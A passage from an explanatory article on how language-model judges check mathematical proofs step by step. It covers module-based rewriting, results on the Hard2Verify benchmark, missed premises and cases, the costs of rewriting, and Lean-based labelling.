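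3. In a call known as calibration, it compares the suspected errors with the original solution, discards false alarms and matches the real errors to the original steps.
4. It repeats the process several times and marks a step as wrong if any run does.

In one solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an early result shows that a set can't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma uses this as if all the nonzero elements had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set $\{1, -2\}$ meets the first condition but not the second. In the rewritten proof, both statements are in the same short prompt, and the judge found the error.

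The judge that checks a module doesn't receive the end of the proof, but the calibration call receives the complete original solution, so later steps can still affect the final verdict on an early one.

### Hard2Verify

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on Hard2Verify, a benchmark that Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built because older tests had become too easy. It has 80 problems from recent competitions, most of which ask for a proof rather than a short answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling every step and found 42% of them wrong.

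Under the benchmark's strict marking, a step fails if it lacks sufficient justification or builds on an earlier mistake, and a solution is correct only if all its steps are. The benchmark has three tasks: label every step, judge the whole solution, and find the first error. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM's F1 for finding the first error was 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on this benchmark. Weak judges did badly mainly because they accepted nearly every step.

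*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for newer models. The table shows balanced accuracy on whole solutions, which is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | Tested by | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Pandit and colleagues | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pandit and colleagues | 85.7 |
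| Claude Sonnet 4 | Pandit and colleagues | 78.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 81.0 |

The two teams used different prompts, so GPT-5's lead doesn't show that newer models are worse judges. The measure also gives a judge full credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if it objects to the wrong step. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), another test of proof checking, requires the judge to agree with experts on the reasons and the error's location, as well as rejecting the proof. Its best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, met that standard on only 55.8% of the flawed proofs.

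### Modules against a judge that receives every step

Barkallah and colleagues compared their module method with an ordinary judge that received all the steps of a Hard2Verify solution at once and labelled each one. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs each, both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the module method wrongly flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. On 16 research-level proofs in which experts had identified 24 errors, a single run of the module method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, about three more than the ordinary judge, which found 54% at almost the same precision.

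The two methods had the same number of runs, but the one that rewrites proofs into modules used many more calls. A rewritten proof has 9.9 modules on average, so one run takes about 22 calls: one to rewrite the proof, about ten to compare the modules with the original, about ten to check them, and one for calibration. Eight runs take about 175 calls, while the ordinary judge needs eight.

More calls alone don't explain the result. Barkallah and colleagues had the judge assess each original step in a separate call with the whole solution in view, which takes about as many calls as checking the modules. This method missed more errors, and needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many as the ordinary judge found in one. Giving the judge only the problem and a single step, with no premises, was even worse.

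Two other variants suggest that the narrow context is only part of the explanation. When the judge received the original steps and the entire rewritten proof in one call, it still beat the ordinary judge, so the rewriting helps even when the judge has the full proof. When the calibration call had to accept every suspected error, the method did worse than the ordinary judge. The module checks produce many false alarms, and the method needs a call with the whole solution to remove them.

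### Missing premises and missing cases

A judge that receives the wrong premises can reject good reasoning. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The generator correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but listed only the second fact as a premise, so the step failed the check. On harder material, premises are often missing from the solution itself. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested Theoria, a system that rewrites answers into small steps and has judges check them. Unstated premises made up 44.4% of the problems its judges reported.

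Theoria can add a missing premise, such as a standard convention, and then accept the step. In its strongest setup on GPQA, 96.3% of the answers it accepted without such additions were right, compared with 78.4% of those that needed one. The two groups contain different questions, so the added premises may not have caused the gap, but an added premise can make a bad step look valid.

A misreading of the problem is harder to catch, because every later step may follow from it. Ling and colleagues give the example of a child with 10 quarters and 17 pennies who receives more pennies. The question was about coins, but the generator treated "pennies" as a unit of money and converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and the checks passed.

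Errors of omission are especially hard to catch by examining one piece at a time, because each piece may be true. Suppose a proof shows that $n^2 + n$ is even when $n$ is even, then concludes that it is even for every whole number. A judge can find the gap by comparing the conclusion with its only premise. But if the proof stops before that conclusion, no step is wrong, and the judge can find the missing case only by comparing the proof with the problem. The module format helps because its top module has to prove the full theorem.

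LLM judges can miss gaps in a proof. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch. Human markers noticed the omission, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step.

### Errors and costs added by rewriting

Rewriting a trace can hide an error, just as summarising it can. If the model restated trace A's first step as "a quarter of 60 is 15", the judge would approve a step that the generator never wrote. Barkallah and colleagues instruct the model not to repair errors silently, and they compare the rewrite with the original to catch any repairs. If the third attempt is still unfaithful, however, the system goes on to check it anyway. Dropping the comparison cut the cost by about a quarter and reduced performance only slightly.

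The rewriting can also fail completely. In a trial of Theoria on 100 problems, 88 runs finished, and in 52 of those no judge saw the argument because the system had not produced a valid set of steps. Often the rewriting model had put a label where the answer belonged. Counting these cases as rejections would make the judges seem far stricter than they were.

Finding the premises also takes extra model calls. Mukherjee and colleagues' method uses one call per step to find the premises and two to check the step, so a ten-step trace takes 30 calls. The checking calls are short, but the model still has to read the full prefix to find the premises. Asking about each pair of steps separately was less precise, and would take 45 calls for the same trace just to find the premises.

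Voting may be a better use of computation for someone who only wants right answers. Theoria's strongest setup answered 35% of the GPQA questions and got 87.6% of those right. Gupta and colleagues then used about as many output tokens to sample eight answers per question, and kept the 35% of questions with the most agreement. Voting got 82.9% of those right. The 4.8-point difference has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it could be due to chance.

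### What a formal proof settles

Lean is a language for writing proofs. A program checks every inference in a Lean proof, so no judge has to decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Barkallah and colleagues intend their format for mathematics that formal libraries don't yet cover, and they regard a formal proof as the stronger guarantee where one is possible.

But a formal proof of the answer doesn't validate the trace. Lean could confirm that 60 − 60/4 = 45 without using trace A's false steps. Scoring the trace requires a matching formal step for each written one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write proofs in this paired form. Lean checked the formal steps, and its results became the labels for the written steps. If a formal step failed, the matching written step and all later ones counted as wrong.

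Some sound steps fail in Lean for purely formal reasons, such as using a valid equation in the wrong direction. A second model therefore reviewed the failures and also discarded proofs whose prose and formal versions disagreed, so the labels depend on a model's judgment as well as on Lean. In a blind check, Claude Opus 5 found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled as wrong. The team then removed the kinds of failure that were mostly formal, but Claude Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps in the two largest remaining groups to be sound.

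The labels were still useful for training. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on them reached 72.8% balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify, compared with 63.1% for the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels. On ProcessBench it did worse, with an F1 of 74.9 against 83.0 for the model trained on PRM800K.

A formal proof can be valid even if its statement doesn't match the problem. Lean would accept a proof that a quarter of 60 is 15, but in the tank problem, 15 is the amount of water already in the tank, not the amount to add. Gupta and colleagues point out that someone therefore has to compare formal statements with the original problems. For research problems, Barkallah and colleagues use a separate call to compare the rewritten theorem with the original problem before checking the proof.
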